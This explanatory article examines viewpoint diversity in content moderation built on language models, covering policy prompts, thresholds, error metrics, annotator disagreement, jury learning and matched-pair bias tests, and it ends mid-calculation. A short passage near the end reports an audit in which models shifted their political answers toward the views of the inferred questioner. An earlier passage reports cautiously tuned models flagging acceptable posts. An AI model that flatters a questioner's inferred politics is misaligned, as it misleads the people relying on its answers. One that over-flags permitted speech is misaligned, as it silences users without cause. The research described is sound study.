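# Viewpoint diversity in automated content moderation built on language models

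## How language models moderate posts, and where a viewpoint can enter

Content moderation means deciding whether an online post stays up, carries a label, reaches fewer people or comes down. Social networks, game companies, review sites and discussion forums all do it. Platforms first relied on human moderators and on software that searched for banned words. They then trained statistical models on posts that people had already judged. They now pass a growing share of the work to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can take a platform's written rules as input and apply them directly to a post.

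People who have read the same rules often disagree about whether a post breaks them. When thousands of moderators work through a queue, their decisions reflect some of that disagreement. A platform that uses one model to judge every post instead applies that model's interpretation of the rules everywhere. Researchers on viewpoint diversity in moderation try to build and test systems that take several interpretations into account.

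### One post, from rule to appeal

For example, a user might write this post under a news story about a hostel for asylum seekers: "These people are wrecking our town. Send every one of them back."

Moderation of a post starts with the platform's written rules, which have grown long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. A platform might, for example, forbid calls to exclude people because of their national origin but permit criticism of immigration policy.

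Someone then turns the rules into a policy prompt, the instructions given to the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a model that classifies text under any policy the user supplies, recommends a prompt with four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples close to the line. In early tests, OpenAI got the best results from policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The guide also advises against words like "generally" and "usually". A 26,000-word rulebook does not fit into one prompt of that length, or even into a few dozen, so someone has to choose which exceptions to keep.

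The model now judges the post. Some models return a 0 or 1, perhaps with the number of the rule and a line of reasoning. Others, such as ShieldGemma, a moderation model built on Google's Gemma 2, return a score. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) explains that ShieldGemma compares how likely the model is to answer "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the content violates the policy, and converts the result into a probability. A threshold turns that number into a decision. If the hostel post scores 0.62, it is flagged at ShieldGemma's threshold of 0.5 but allowed at a threshold of 0.7.

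Large models are slow and expensive to run on every post, so OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that its own system should examine more closely. After a post is flagged, the platform can remove it, label it, show it to fewer people or escalate it to a human reviewer. The user who posted it can usually appeal. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use language models at this stage to summarise long threads for the human reviewer and draft the explanation sent to the user.

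### Learning from labels and reading the policy

The older machine-learning method learns from examples. Annotators study the guidelines and label thousands of posts, and engineers train a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) to match their labels. As OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common. It would classify the hostel post by its resemblance to posts that annotators had flagged. If the platform changes its rule, annotators have to label posts again and engineers have to retrain the classifier.

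Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify named the newer method in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025). The platform puts the text of its policy and the post into a prompt, and the model returns a category. To change a rule, the platform edits the text. Palla and colleagues say this loses the redundancy of having thousands of labels, where one annotator's misreading does little damage because the others outweigh it. The prompt's wording must therefore convey every nuance of the policy, and the only way to check that it does is to compare the model's decisions with those of people.

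OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy directly. The two methods also overlap, because a model that reads the policy can learn from human judgements too. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it when its labels matched the judgements of human experts. Safety Reasoner receives the rules as text, but it learned how to interpret rules partly from those experts.

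### Counting mistakes

A moderation system can flag an acceptable post (a false positive) or miss a violating one (a false negative). The illustrative counts in this table reproduce the rates that Majumdar and colleagues measured for Google's Gemini 3.5 on randomly chosen posts, 2.7% of which broke the rules. The prompt included Bluesky's full policy.

| | Breaks the rules | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
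| Flagged | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 958 | 967 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 18 of 33, or 0.55. Recall is the share of violating posts that the system catches, here 18 of 27, or 0.67. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 0.60. Accuracy would mislead here because violations are rare. The system in the table classifies 976 of 1,000 posts correctly, only three more than a system that never flagged anything.

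Bluesky's own moderation service, which mixes automated labels with human decisions, made no false flags on the random posts but had a recall of only 0.12, for an F1 of 0.22. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a recall of 0.58, but more than two in three of its flags were wrong. Which of these a platform should prefer depends on how bad it thinks each kind of mistake is. F1 has an answer built in. In terms of counts, it equals

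$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP stands for correct flags, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives. A wrongful flag therefore costs exactly as much as a missed violation. Someone who thinks it worse to silence a speaker than to leave an insult standing has reason to reject that exchange rate, and so does someone who thinks the opposite.

The counts also depend on how the researchers read Bluesky's rules. Two of them labelled each post and a third settled their disagreements, so a "mistake" in this benchmark is a label that differs from theirs.

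### Viewpoint, topic and policy

A viewpoint is a position on a contested question, or a way of weighing harm against freedom, that leads people to judge the same post differently. Posts on the same topic can express opposed viewpoints, as with the hostel post and a post that welcomes the hostel, which are both about asylum. A system may flag many posts about asylum simply because the topic attracts abuse. Finding evidence of a skewed viewpoint would require comparing how the system treats opposed positions expressed in comparably harsh language.

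A viewpoint also differs from the policy. Two moderators can both accept and correctly understand a rule against calls to exclude people because of their national origin, yet disagree about whether "send every one of them back" violates it. One reads the phrase as such a call, while the other reads it as a crude demand to the government about asylum law and leaves it up.

Models disagree in a similar way. Majumdar and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 the same 177-rule Bluesky policy and had each model cite the rules behind its decisions. The two usually agreed, but when they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. In one recurring pattern, Gemma labelled a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen passed it and cited the exceptions. The policy did not specify how much weight to give each. When two of the researchers independently reviewed these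 rude-or-safe cases, they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

This is good evidence that a policy leaves room for a viewpoint. However, Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the models favour particular speakers or targets, so the evidence does not identify a viewpoint.

### Where a viewpoint gets in

A viewpoint can enter most visibly through the wording of the rules. ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs and permits content that refers to a protected group in a positive way. When a member of such a group greets a friend with a reclaimed slur, the greeting arguably falls under both clauses, and the explicit mention of slurs probably makes a flag more likely. Palla and colleagues worry that if a model handles flat rules better than rules that depend on context, a platform has a reason to write flat rules, whatever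 its users need.

Before anyone writes a policy prompt, the base model has learned from vast amounts of web text which words usually go together, and in what contexts. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe the basis of its decisions as a "warped mirror of past language". If a community has given an old insult a new meaning, the model may still apply the old meaning. The influence of this early training is hard to isolate because a finished model has also gone through other training. When Gemma and Qwen disagree about a rude post, we can't tell from their answers alone which stage of training made the difference.

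Annotators' labels reflect their own sense of harm, and their disagreements follow patterns. Kath and colleagues review an experiment in which people with a strong tendency to think badly of themselves labelled significantly more messages as harmful. A classifier trained on the labels learns whichever judgements prevailed.

Developers then tune the base model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Kath and colleagues cite a comparison in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which had only instruction tuning, flagged too little abuse, while Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5, whose developers had also used human feedback to make them cautious, flagged too much. Those models are now old, but Majumdar and colleagues found a related effect in Llama Guard 4, a newer model that Meta tuned to detect a fixed list of harms. When given Bluesky's policy in place of its own, Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of 0.24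 on random posts, while Llama 4, the general-purpose baseline, reached 0.44 with the same policy. This is most likely because tuning had fixed a standard in Llama Guard 4 that a new prompt could only partly displace.

Such standards are hard to inspect because developers do not specify them formally. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four leading models for their own safety rules, then sorted the answers into types such as absolute and conditional. Agreement between the models on the type of rule was only 11%.

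Changing a prompt's style can change moderation decisions even when its meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues took 2,115 playlist requests that moderators at a music platform had labelled, and ran them through GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the policy phrased in several styles. The model was right 78.90% of the time with altered punctuation and 78.97% with more concise wording, a difference well within chance. Yet the two versions produced different decisions on some of the same requests, so a team that compared only the averages would miss that some users' requests would be blocked under one prompt and allowed under the other. Changes to the policy's content have a larger effect. In the Bluesky experiments, adding detailed enforcement rules to bare definitions roughly halved the rate at which models flagged posts.

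The platform does not control every instruction that the model receives. Neumann and colleagues point out that general-purpose models prioritize their developer's instructions over those of its customers. A platform's moderation rule may therefore not take full effect if it conflicts with the developer's instructions.

The last place a viewpoint can enter is the threshold, the score above which the system removes a post. A lower threshold catches more violations but also removes more acceptable posts, so setting it means weighing harm against freedom. A threshold can also favour one side by accident. If a model gives slightly higher scores to posts in one political idiom than to equivalent posts in another, a single threshold will remove more of the first group.

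### A narrow system and a shared one

People sometimes want a moderation system to take a narrow view. A religious forum may have strict rules and members who joined because of them, and anyone who dislikes its decisions can post somewhere else. OpenAI presents gpt-oss-safeguard as a tool for sites that want to set their own rules like this, and gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to classify posts about cheating.

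Many platforms may apply the same view if they rely on the same model or on models that behave alike, a state known as monoculture. If one of them wrongly removes a post, the next will probably remove it too. Palla and colleagues compare this risk to the Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, whose standard guidelines for American broadcasters made local stations resemble one another and pushed diverse communities towards mainstream norms. They warn that policy-as-prompt could have a similar effect, but do not measure whether platforms have already converged.

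A platform can broaden the range of viewpoints in its own system by adding judges with different instructions. Mistakes shared across platforms need a different remedy, because if every platform adds such judges on top of the same base model, each system may become more varied while all of them keep making the same mistakes.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. Meta said that its Community Standards would not change and that people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

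The announcement reported strong early results. The systems caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. They work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. However, people with opposed politics mostly agree that scams and sexual solicitation should come down, so these results are weak evidence of how well the systems would handle the hostel post.

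*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, adds that Meta aimed for AI to do more than 90% of the review for some types of content by the end of the year, and that Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. Meta had also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. If Gemma and Qwen are any guide, switching models can change how a system interprets the same rules.

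*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts complaints from Meta employees that the Guardian published on 25 November 2026. The employees say the moderation systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up. They also say users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to "the same set of rules" and that claims of political enforcement are baseless. It also said its latest tests show the new systems making 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average while finding 10% more actual violations.

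Both accounts could be true, because total mistakes can fall while mistakes on one side's posts rise. Suppose that human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 50 on posts that oppose immigration and 50 on posts that support it, and that a model makes 87, with 60 on posts that oppose it and 27 on posts that support it. The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 20% more on posts that oppose immigration. Meta's statement includes no starting error rate, and no breakdown by viewpoint or language that would rule this out. The promise of the same rules for everyone does not rule it out either, since the moderators who disagreed about the hostel post were applying the same rule.

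It is also unclear what counts as a "mistake." Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that, for its regular reports, the company estimates precision by sampling posts it has acted on and having reviewers label them again under its own policies, with a third person to break ties. If the new systems are tested the same way, any interpretation the model shares with Meta's reviewers counts as correct, however much people outside the company dispute it. A model trained on reviewers' past decisions is likely to share many of their interpretations.

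Meta's published error rates also need careful reading, because they use different denominators. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was wrong by Meta's own standard. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts content removed in error at less than 0.1% of all content in late 2025. This second figure divides mistakes by everything that users post, which is hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. The same report mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

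Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The rise coincides with the new systems, but such outside counts are at most suggestive. The rise could also reflect more people reporting to the group, or political events that drew more enforcement of every kind.

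Better evidence would have to come from Meta. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, warns in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that algorithms can "lean to one side of ideological divides". In response to the March announcement, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, urged Meta in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. The figures Meta gave the Guardian eight months later were overall averages.

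## Deciding whose judgement counts as correct

The error rates for Meta's systems and for the Bluesky benchmark depend on who labelled the posts. If other people had labelled them, the same system could have had a higher or lower error rate while making the same decisions.

### What a majority vote leaves out

When researchers build a dataset to train or test a moderation system, they usually show each post to several annotators and keep the most common answer. If three of five annotators find the hostel post acceptable and two think it breaks the rule, the dataset lists it as acceptable, just as it would if all five had agreed. A classifier trained on that dataset gets no information about the disagreement.

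The same people can lose a majority vote repeatedly. If a fifth of annotators object to a certain kind of post and everyone else accepts it, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will object only about 6% of the time. Training tends to reduce the minority's influence further, because a classifier that sees mostly "acceptable" labels for such posts learns to label nearly all of them acceptable.

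Split votes are common. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people rated how toxic they found social media comments, and 85% of the comments drew some disagreement. (The count is a broad one. It includes disagreement over whether people were comfortable seeing the comment on any platform.)

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured the disagreement among annotators that a majority label hides. They used a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, of 1.8 million comments, each labelled by four to ten annotators. The best published classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.95 on this task. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

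That 0.95 was calculated with the majority label as the correct answer. Gordon and colleagues instead treated each annotator's opinion as correct for that annotator. If annotators split six to four on a comment, any single verdict is therefore wrong for some of them. On this test, even a hypothetical classifier that reproduced every majority label scored only 0.73. A real model, built to a design popular in Jigsaw's public competition, scored 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 here.

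The drop mostly measures how many people a single answer leaves unsatisfied, and is a poor measure of the classifiers' skill. The imaginary classifier had a recall of 0.49, so about half of all the individual judgements of "toxic" came from people whom the majority had overruled. Because that classifier answers only yes or no, a model that ranked comments by the share of people who object could beat 0.73, but a platform that must keep or remove each post would still disappoint the same people. The adjustment barely changes scores on tasks where people agree. When Gordon and colleagues applied it to identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, a perfect predictor of the majority still had an accuracy of 99.7%.

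### Recording opinions or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a team should decide what its labels are for before collecting them. In descriptive labelling, annotators record their own opinions, while in prescriptive labelling they apply a written rule even if they disagree with it. If the team wanted opinions, the two objections to the hostel post are a finding. If it wanted the rule applied, they suggest that someone misread the rule or that its wording is unclear.

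To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second answered whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. The results below give Fleiss' kappa for each group, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

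| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People who were given the short definition disagreed with each other about as much as people who were asked for their own opinion, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided each group. Apparently, people who had the definition filled its gaps with their own views.

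Prescriptive labels are better for day-to-day enforcement. A platform that promises everyone the same rules needs to know whether its system applies them, and users can read and dispute a written rule but not the private opinions of anonymous annotators. Descriptive labels are more useful earlier, when a platform is deciding what the rule should be, or wants to know which posts divide its users and how many users would accept a given decision. They are also expensive to collect properly. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post.

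Many dataset creators give a few people a vague definition and take a majority vote. The resulting labels are neither a survey of opinion nor the application of a rule.

Guidelines can be unfair even when annotators reach a kappa of 0.78. If twenty people consistently apply a lopsided rule, their labels reflect the viewpoint of whoever wrote it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline each label is based on. A team could then tell whether two annotators who disagreed had applied different guidelines or read the same one differently. Rule citations allowed much the same distinction for Gemma and Qwen in the Bluesky experiments.

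### Politics, beliefs and identity

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that annotators differ in systematic ways, which makes it important who they are. In the first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing not aimed at any group.

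Annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings of the anti-Black posts much better than their race did. Those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of racial minorities, saw less racism in these posts (a correlation of −0.57, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). Racism ratings also correlated with the belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted (−0.47), conservative politics (−0.44), and the belief that hate speech harms its targets (+0.53). Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts, and differed only slightly in how offensive they found them (3.85 out of 5 for Black annotators and 3.59 for white annotators).

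Conservative annotators were stricter than liberals about some posts. They rated the swearing as more offensive and, in a second study with 173 annotators and 571 posts, also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. A team that replaced liberal annotators with conservative ones might therefore get a dataset that flags fewer anti-Black posts and more swearing. The effect on anti-Black posts is less certain, because the second study, which imitated ordinary dataset-building with six annotators per post, no longer found a significant link between politics and ratings of those posts. Annotators' racist beliefs were still linked to their ratings.

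In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) addressed another weakness of most datasets, that few people judge each item. They recruited raters in the United States from different age and racial groups, and had each rater judge the same 350 conversations in which a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After removing careless raters, they had 104 judgements of each conversation. A trust and safety expert at Google had also labelled each conversation, and five more experts had checked the label.

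In DICES, the experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The experts rated 30% unsafe that the crowd rated safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. Replacing the crowd's labels with the experts' would therefore change about a third of the "correct" answers, mostly from safe to unsafe. The figures don't show whether the experts were spotting dangers that lay people miss or applying a stricter standard. DICES is also limited as evidence about moderation, because its items are chatbot conversations and it records the raters' race, gender and age but not their politics.

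Recent work interprets differences between groups of annotators more cautiously. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) examines how annotators' race relates to the wording that leads them to rate a comment as hateful. It describes the differences in terms of which cues go with higher ratings, and warns against reading them as stable properties of racial groups or individual annotators.

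### Why two annotators disagree

Some votes split because people misclick, misread, lack context or are confused by badly worded rules, rather than because their values differ. A platform that represented each of these disagreements in its decisions would be treating mistakes as viewpoints.

Noise is the easiest of these to measure, because an annotator can judge the same comment twice. Jigsaw's data contain about 100,000 repeated judgements. Let $r$ be the share of repeats on which annotators contradict themselves, and $p$ the chance that any one label departs from the answer the annotator would usually give. A contradiction occurs when exactly one of the two labels departs from the usual answer, so

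$$r = 2p(1-p)$$

For comments that split annotators roughly 60 to 40, Gordon and colleagues found an $r$ of 0.29, which makes $p$ about 0.18. Correcting for that much noise changes a 60–40 vote to roughly 65–35, so some of the minority votes were slips, but most of the division remained. Over the whole dataset, about 12% of labels were slips.

Asking annotators the same question twice does not reveal that they lack context. An annotator who sees "These people are wrecking our town" without the news story above it may think it refers to burglars, and will probably make the same guess next week. Someone with identical values who guesses "asylum seekers" will give the opposite label. Showing annotators the thread fixes this, though sometimes they would also need to know who is speaking. Sap and colleagues note that the meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on the identity of the speaker and listener,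 and they found that more conservative annotators rated posts containing one as significantly more racist.

Unclear rules need to be improved, but it is hard to say how much of the disagreement they cause. Agreement rose sharply when Röttger and colleagues supplied detailed guidelines, both because the guidelines filled gaps in the definition and because the accompanying question discouraged annotators from using their own judgement. A disagreement is most plausibly about values if it persists when the same people judge the post again with its context and a clear rule, and if their other beliefs predict which side they take. Few datasets allow all of these checks. Aroyo and colleagues concede that even with more than a hundred raters per conversation, they could not fully separate sincere belief from rater error and poor task design.

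### Measuring each annotator's strictness

In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) let annotators differ and estimated by how much. For their Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 11,143 workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit in 2019. The public release has 39,565 comments and 7,912 annotators, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*.

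Annotators answered ten questions about each comment. Some were mild, such as whether it was disrespectful or insulting. Others asked whether it dehumanised a group, or called for violence or genocide. A statistical model then combined the answers. For any two neighbouring answers to a question, say "agree" and "strongly agree", it assumes that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{more hateful answer})}{P(\text{less hateful answer})} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau$$

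Here $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, and $\delta$ is how extreme a comment must be before people say yes to that question. $\delta$ is far higher for a question about genocide than for one about disrespect. The term $\tau$ represents the step between the two answers, and $\alpha$ is how high the annotator's bar is for calling something hateful. Specialists call $\alpha$ "severity", which is confusing because an annotator with a high $\alpha$ flags less.

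Suppose a comment has $\theta = 1$ and a yes-or-no question has $\delta$ and $\tau$ both equal to 0. An annotator with a low threshold for saying yes, $\alpha = -1$, has log odds of 2 and says yes 88% of the time. An annotator with $\alpha = 1$ has log odds of 0 and says yes 50% of the time. The two will often disagree about this comment without either making a mistake.

The model can estimate $\alpha$ only if annotators label some of the same comments. Each person therefore labelled 26 comments, six from a shared reference set and the rest distributed so that shared comments linked all the annotators. If someone gives milder answers than others did to the same comments, the estimate of that person's $\alpha$ rises. Annotators can disagree with one another, but each has to be consistent, so Kennedy and colleagues removed those whose answers fitted no stable pattern.

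The method is of limited use to anyone interested in viewpoints, because it measures annotators' strictness only to adjust for it and still produces a single score per comment. It also assigns each annotator one level of strictness for all comments, while the conservatives in Sap and colleagues' studies were strict about some kinds of post and lenient about others.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the corpus to place language models on the same scale as people. They had nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer the ten questions about 70 reference comments. All nine had a lower bar than the median human annotator. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher bars. A team that saves money by having a language model label its data therefore also changes whose judgement counts, and will probably end up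 with more comments flagged.

Sachdeva and Boudol then stopped assuming that each rater applies a single threshold, and estimated how far each model's threshold shifted with the group that a comment targeted. The shift was significant in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall threshold would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. These shifts are measured against the ratings of a particular set of American annotators, not a neutral standard.

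### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), by a team at Stanford and Apple, introduced a method designed to keep annotators' differences in the final decision. Whoever runs a moderation system chooses a jury from among the annotators, and the method predicts how that jury would vote. It dates from before platforms could hand their rules to a chatbot, and it is built on BERTweet, a small language model trained on English tweets. It works in five steps.

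1. **Model each annotator.** Gordon and colleagues took the toxicity survey in which 85% of comments drew disagreement. It holds 107,620 comments with five ratings each, on a scale from 0 to 4, from 17,280 people who also reported their race, gender, politics and other details. The team trained a system similar to those that recommend films. From the text of a comment, an annotator's groups and that annotator's own past ratings, it predicts the rating he or she would give to a comment that nobody has rated.
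2. **Allot seats.** The operator describes who should fill each of twelve seats, for example six women and six men, with liberals and conservatives in equal number.
3. **Sample juries.** The software draws real annotators who fit the descriptions, and repeats the draw until it has 100 juries.
4. **Predict votes.** It predicts each juror's rating and averages the twelve ratings in each jury.
5. **Take the median of the means.** The middle value of the 100 averages is the verdict, and 1 or more counts as toxic.

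If there were only three juries, and their averages for the hostel post were 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9, the verdict would be the median, 1.1, and the post would count as toxic. The verdict would be the same if the highest average were 1.2 instead of 1.9, which helps protect it from an unusual draw of jurors or a few badly predicted ones. The operator also sees how many juries disagreed with the verdict, and can ask for the smallest change in jury seats that would reverse it.

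Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on the chat platform Discord, to each compose a jury for an imaginary social network. Two misunderstood a field on the form, which left 16 juries to analyse. Compared with the annotators in the dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, the juries' decisions differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments, and annotators had disagreed more about those comments than about the rest.

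The jury model was also better at predicting the ratings of the individual jurors the moderators had chosen. On the scale from 0 to 4, its average error was 0.62, against 1.05 for the standard classifier. Some of that gain is inevitable, because a standard classifier makes only one prediction per comment, which cannot match all twelve jurors when they disagree. The more informative result is that the standard classifier's accuracy varied more between groups. Its average error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, while the jury model's errors were 0.62 and 0.65.

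The 14% is the share of decisions that changed, and nobody asked the moderators or their communities whether the new decisions were better. Some of the changes may have come from the different model rather than the choice of jurors, because the comparison was with a standard classifier and not with a jury that mirrored the dataset. The moderators also diversified race and gender far more than politics. The shares of liberals and conservatives on their juries did not differ significantly from those in the dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a politically rebalanced jury would do.

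Later researchers have adapted the idea in several ways. *Venire* (2024) uses the same toxicity ratings to predict which comments people will disagree about, so that a panel of moderators can review those first. In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues drop the collective verdict and have language-model agents filter content to suit each user. Others have a language model play a member of a group, which requires no ratings from real people, but the resulting judgements are no longer linked to any actual juror.

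### Who belongs on the jury, and when to call one

Seats on these juries are allocated by group, but group membership only roughly predicts what a person thinks. In Gordon and colleagues' own results, the standard classifier's average error across all annotators was 0.90. Adding information about each annotator's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the individual's past ratings as well reduced it to 0.61. Group membership alone therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Sap and colleagues similarly found that beliefs predicted ratings of anti-Black posts better than race did.

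Jury learning partly avoids the problem, since it predicts individuals' judgements and draws different members of a group each time. But the operator still allots seats by group. The operator can specify three Black jurors, for example, but the range of opinion among them depends on the draw. A platform that wants a range of viewpoints could instead allot seats by annotators' beliefs, for instance about free speech and the harm of hate speech. Collecting this information would not take long, since Sap and colleagues reduced each of their attitude scales to a single question for their second study. But the platform would have to hold records of people's political and moral beliefs, and Gordon and colleagues already worry about leaks of the personal details that their method needs.

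Small groups pose another difficulty. The test data included only 54 annotators who were Hispanic, male and conservative, and many annotators had rated no more than about 20 comments. Predictions for such jurors rely heavily on the ratings of similar people, so they are the most likely to miss disagreement within a group.

An operator who picks the jury can pack it, and Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They respond that a majority vote also has an implicit jury, made up of whoever signed up for the labelling work. In their dataset that jury was 74% white, and no one had chosen it on purpose. They propose that platforms publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try alternatives, which they compare to the right of parties in American courts to object when the other side strikes jurors on improper grounds. Publication lets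 people challenge the choice, but it doesn't settle who should win when one faction wants more conservatives and another wants more members of the groups under attack. A platform could also use the jury to deflect blame for its own policy.

Some violations are questions of fact, such as whether a post reveals someone's home address, and twelve predicted votes are a poor way to answer them. Nearly everyone agrees about some other violations. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which views of sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful. A jury would cost more in such cases and rarely change the result.

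Even on contested posts, a platform that enforces a written rule needs jurors who have judged posts under that rule, with its exceptions in front of them. The annotators in jury learning instead rated how toxic they found a comment, which is a descriptive label. Jurors who vote on how much a post upsets them are making a new rule for each post. For the hostel post, jurors applying the written rule could usefully decide whether "send every one of them back" amounts to a call to exclude people because of their national origin.

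## Testing a single model for uneven treatment of viewpoints

Once a platform has decided what its rule means, it can check whether its model applies the rule consistently across viewpoints. Asking the model about its politics is the easiest check, but a poor one. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put survey questions to several models and varied what the prompt revealed about the questioner. When the questioner seemed to come from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the answers moved much closer to those of Republicans. When the questioner seemed to come from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, the answers changed little, probably because the default answers were already close to those of Democrats. Answers that depend this much on who is asking are weak evidence of which posts a model will flag, so it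 is better to test its flagging directly.

### Matched pairs

The test starts by giving every model in the comparison the same policy prompt, word for word. Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed rules lower flag rates, so two models with different prompts could have different flag rates just because of the prompts.

Testers then write pairs of posts that differ only in the group or political side they target, such as "Republicans are ruining this town" and "Democrats are ruining this town". The swap must not change the rest of the meaning, which is difficult. "Send every one of them back" is a demand for deportation when it refers to asylum seekers, but makes little sense when it refers to Democrats. Posts that take opposed positions are even harder to match. The counterpart of the hostel post would be an attack on the people who want the hostel closed, which can't be written by changing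 a single word. To build such pairs, testers can ask people from both sides to rate how harsh each post is, and discard the pairs with uneven ratings.

The model judges every post separately, and the testers compare how often it flags each version. They then repeat the comparison with all the models set to the same overall flag rate, because a model that flags nearly everything has almost no room to treat the sides differently. Suppose one model flags 29% of attacks on side A and 26% of attacks on side B, while another flags 96% and 95.5%. If the testers raise the second model's threshold until it flags only as many posts as the first, it might flag 32% and 23%, a wider gap than the first model's. This step requires models that return scores. If a model answers only yes or no, the testers would have to rewrite the prompt to change its flag rate, and the policy would no longer be held constant.

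### A worked example

In this invented example, a model judges 1,000 matched pairs.

| | Flags the version targeting B | Passes the version targeting B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the version targeting A | 200 | 90 |
| Passes the version targeting A | 60 | 650 |

The model flags 290 attacks on side A and 260 on side B, a gap of 3 percentage points. The 850 pairs on which it made the same decision twice reveal nothing about the direction of any skew, so McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 150:

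$$\chi^2 = \frac{(90-60)^2}{90+60} = \frac{900}{150} = 6.0$$

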